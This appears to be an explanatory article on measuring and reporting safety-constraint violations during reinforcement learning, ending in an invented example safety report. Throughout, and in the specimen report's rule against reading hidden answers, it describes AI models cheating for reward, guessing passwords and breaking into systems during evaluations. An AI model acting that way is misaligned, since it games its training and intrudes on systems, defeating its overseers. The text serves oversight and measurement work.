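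The proofs by Xiong, Li, Ma and their colleagues require a finite set of situations that the agent visits repeatedly. A language model's situation is the whole text so far, and long texts rarely repeat. Language model developers therefore can't rely on the bounds from these proofs and have to count violations instead.

### Algorithms that end safely but train unsafely

Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation for four constrained algorithms on the easiest level of eight simulated robot tasks. They trained each algorithm with ten seeds for 500 million time steps. In Humanoid Velocity, a humanoid has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Three of the four algorithms exceeded the cost limit during training on this task, but all four ended within it, so a table of final results would list all four as safe.

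P3O, which increases its penalty on cost while the policy is over the limit, was the worst of the three. Its average excess over training was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, was the exception. It stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned to do the task.

The ranking by final results can be nearly the reverse of the ranking by training violations. Across all tasks and three difficulty levels, P3O had the highest reward among the safe final policies in 8 of 24 cases, more than any other algorithm. But it also had the most cumulative violation on nearly every task where any of the four algorithms exceeded the limit. PPOLag and PPOPID, which adjust the penalty weight during training, had similar final results. PPOPID damps the adjustments, and it violated less than PPOLag on every task where either violated the limit.

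A cumulative violation of zero can also be misleading. On two tasks, the limit was too loose to test anything, since no algorithm ever exceeded it and even an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost ended within it. On Humanoid Velocity, FOCOPS kept violations low because its robot hardly moved forward and so seldom broke the speed limit. To interpret a zero, readers need to know the algorithm's reward and the cost of an unconstrained algorithm on the same task.

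CumViol also uses costs from separate tests of the policy, whereas Ray and colleagues recommended counting the costs the agent incurs during training. Periodic tests can miss a short burst of violations between them. If training adds randomness to the agent's actions and the tests don't, the tests will also miss the violations that the randomness causes.

Belouadah and colleagues tested how quickly algorithms recover from a violation. Their algorithm, also called CSPO, corrects the policy more strongly when a small change would do little to reduce the violation, and more cautiously when it would do a lot. CSPO had the shortest average time to safety on six of nine simulated tasks, each run with five seeds, and an algorithm called APPO had the shortest on the other three. In Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach targets while avoiding hazards, CSPO took 3.1 rounds, PPOLag 7.1 and FOCOPS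 21.5.

Some of the differences are too small to rank the algorithms. On Car Goal, CSPO took 4.2 rounds to recover and APPO took 4.4, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 across seeds. Faster recovery doesn't imply fewer violations. On Humanoid, CSPO recovered in 4.9 rounds and another algorithm, CUP, in 6.3, but CSPO had 101 violations on average and CUP had 36.

Chance may account for many of these short breaches. If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit and the noise in each round is independent, the measured cost exceeds the limit about half of the time, and the average breach lasts two rounds. CSPO usually settles just below the limit. In the Ant task, its final cost was 24.5 against a limit of 25, and it had 123 violations. On Hopper, its final cost was 7.1, and it had 13 violations. A developer who wants few violations should therefore aim for a rate clearly below the limit.

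*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) adds a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which is based on the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps and calculated separately for each third of training. On the Circle2D-3 task, two algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's unsafe steps came in much longer stretches. A robot that repeatedly touches the edge of a forbidden area may need only a small correction, but one that stays inside may have failed to learn the rule. For a language model, a developer could similarly report the longest series of forbidden actions in an episode, which can't be seen from the number of episodes with violations.

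### Should violations during training count?

The argument for reporting only the final policy after training in a sealed simulation is that a simulated robot that crashes injures nobody, and people will only ever use the final policy. Ray and colleagues agree that dangerous exploration is usually no concern if all training is simulated.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) notes that an agent whose only safety signal is the failure itself has to fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid. The paper's algorithm deliberately overestimates danger. It reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods but could not eliminate them.

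Rewarding developers for having few violations during training could make the final policy worse. An algorithm that hardly explores would get a good score, as FOCOPS did on Humanoid Velocity. With language models, developers sometimes add environments that give the model chances to cheat, in order to train it not to. Those environments raise the number of violations in training, so a developer judged by that number would have a reason to remove them.

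These arguments are weaker when training affects the real world. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run and is too damaged to continue. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move out of simulators because some settings, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate. For language models, there is little public evidence of serious harm from training itself. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed happened during evaluations rather than training. But Mythos 5.1 learned to guess passwords on simulated computers, which would have been a real intrusion on live systems.

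Violations in a sealed simulation can still matter if they earn reward, because the model can learn to misbehave more widely, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with faulty environments. A developer could discover such a habit by testing the final policy, but only if the tests include a situation that triggers it. The developer can use training records to decide which situations to test.

This is the main point of disagreement for training in a sealed simulation. If the final tests could find everything the model had learned, the training record would add nothing to the assessment of the final policy. The record becomes more useful as the tests become less complete.

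The final policy may also look safer than it is because of how the developer chose it. Suppose 20 saved checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 1%. The developer tests each on 200 independent episodes and releases the one with the fewest violations. There is a 94% chance that at least one checkpoint has no violations in its test, in which case the released model's measured rate would be 0% even though its true rate is 1%.

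Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes solves this problem. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten episodes at a time to choose one checkpoint from each of ten training runs, then tested each chosen checkpoint on 1,000 episodes. It reports averages, the worst violation in all 10,000 test episodes, and the lowest share of safe episodes in any run. If checkpoints really differ in safety, choosing a safer one is sensible, as long as the developer releases the checkpoint that the report describes.

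Filtering a system's actions during evaluation can hide even more than choosing a favorable checkpoint. *MC-CPO* (2026) compared ways to train a simulated tutoring system that could earn more reward by breaking its constraints. In one version, a filter restricted the system's actions during evaluation but not during training. Training was therefore the same as with no protection, and the system violated the constraints in nearly every training episode. A reader who saw only the filtered evaluation could not tell that safety depended entirely on the filter. The paper's own method applied the constraints during training. Its violation rate stayed close to zero after an early period, but its reward was 0.600, compared with 0.999 for the unconstrained version.

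The most useful measure depends on the harm that the developer is trying to prevent.

| Situation | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed simulation, and only the final policy is released | Final-policy rate, from a new test after the choice of checkpoint | Results with and without filters |
| Training with access to live systems, where every violation does harm | Total count, by severity | Share of episodes screened, and violations the detector may have missed |
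| Limit on every policy, for example because staff use checkpoints during the run | Positive excess | Highest rate and longest period above the limit |
| Fixed budget for the whole run | Signed average excess | Rates for each part of the run |
| Faulty scoring that may reward violations | Number of violations that earned reward | Tests of related behavior in the final policy |
| Comparison of learning algorithms | Positive excess and final cost | Reward, number of seeds, and an unconstrained algorithm |

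### A specimen safety report

A report on a real run can include most of these measures and still be short. The example below describes an invented run that starts like run A, but this time the developer monitors the run and responds to the rise after step 600. The report begins with the plan, which the developer fixed before training.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Rule | The model must not read hidden answers or tests |
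| Limit | 1% of episodes at every step |
| Events with a limit of zero | Connections to outside systems; software blocks them and alerts staff |
| Training episodes | 1,000 per step: ten attempts at each of 100 tasks |
| Sampling | All ten attempts at 20 randomly chosen tasks per step |
| Detector | A language model; people check every flag and only confirmed violations count |
| Looks | After every step |
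| Alarm rule | A bet against the limit on each step's average, with a stake of 50 and the initial wealth spread over 1,000 starting steps; alarm when wealth reaches 50 |
| False alarm probability | 2% for the original run, 0.5% held back for a restart |
| Response to an alarm | Test a frozen checkpoint on 5,000 tasks; pause if the rate is above the limit |
| Final test | The policy at step 1,000, with one attempt at each of 5,000 new tasks and no filter |

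The report then lists alarms and responses. Wealth reached 50 at step 650. The developer froze that checkpoint and found 104 violations in 5,000 tasks, a rate of 2.1% with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 2.5%. Staff paused the run, read the flagged transcripts and traced the increase to environments added at step 601, which left answer files readable. They removed these environments and repeated the training from the step 600 checkpoint. The restarted test raised no alarm, and the model did not try to connect to outside systems.

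| Period | Episodes screened | Confirmed violations | Of these, earned reward | Rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–600 | 120,000 | 1,188 | 31 | 0.99% (0.89–1.09%) |
| Steps 601–650, discarded | 10,000 | 214 | 97 | 2.1% (1.7–2.6%) |
| Steps 601–1,000, repeated | 80,000 | 408 | 6 | 0.51% (0.43–0.59%) |
| Whole run | 210,000 | 1,810 | 134 | 0.86% (0.79–0.93%) |
| Final policy | 5,000 | 26 | not scored | 0.52% (0.34–0.76%) |

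The total includes the 50 discarded steps. Returning to a checkpoint removes their influence on the final policy, but it would not have undone the damage if the model had been working on live systems. The separate rows are necessary because the average for the whole run is below the limit and doesn't show that the rate was about twice the limit for 50 steps.

The detector screened a fifth of the tasks, so the developer estimates that there were 9,050 detectable violations across all 1,050,000 episodes, with an interval from about 8,300 to 9,800. The positive excess, calculated in blocks of 50 steps, is 0.10. Chance would produce about 0.04 of that in the first 600 steps if the true rate were exactly 1%.

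The intervals for the training periods use the earlier clustering factor of 3.7 and are slightly narrower because the screened tasks make up a fifth of the total. Correlation between steps does not widen them, since the developer draws a new random sample of tasks at each step and estimates only what happened in this run. Predicting violations in another run would require several seeds, and the interval would probably be much wider. The final test needs no clustering factor because it includes only one attempt per task.

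The detector found 90 of 100 violations that staff had planted to test it, so its sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%. Dividing the final policy's rate by 0.90 gives a corrected rate of 0.58%. Dividing the upper end of the rate's interval by the lower end of the sensitivity's interval gives 0.93%, which is still within the limit. Both calculations assume that the model's own violations are as easy to detect as the planted ones.

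The sampling plan could be improved by screening two attempts at each of the 100 tasks, which would take the same effort and make the intervals for the training periods less than half as wide.
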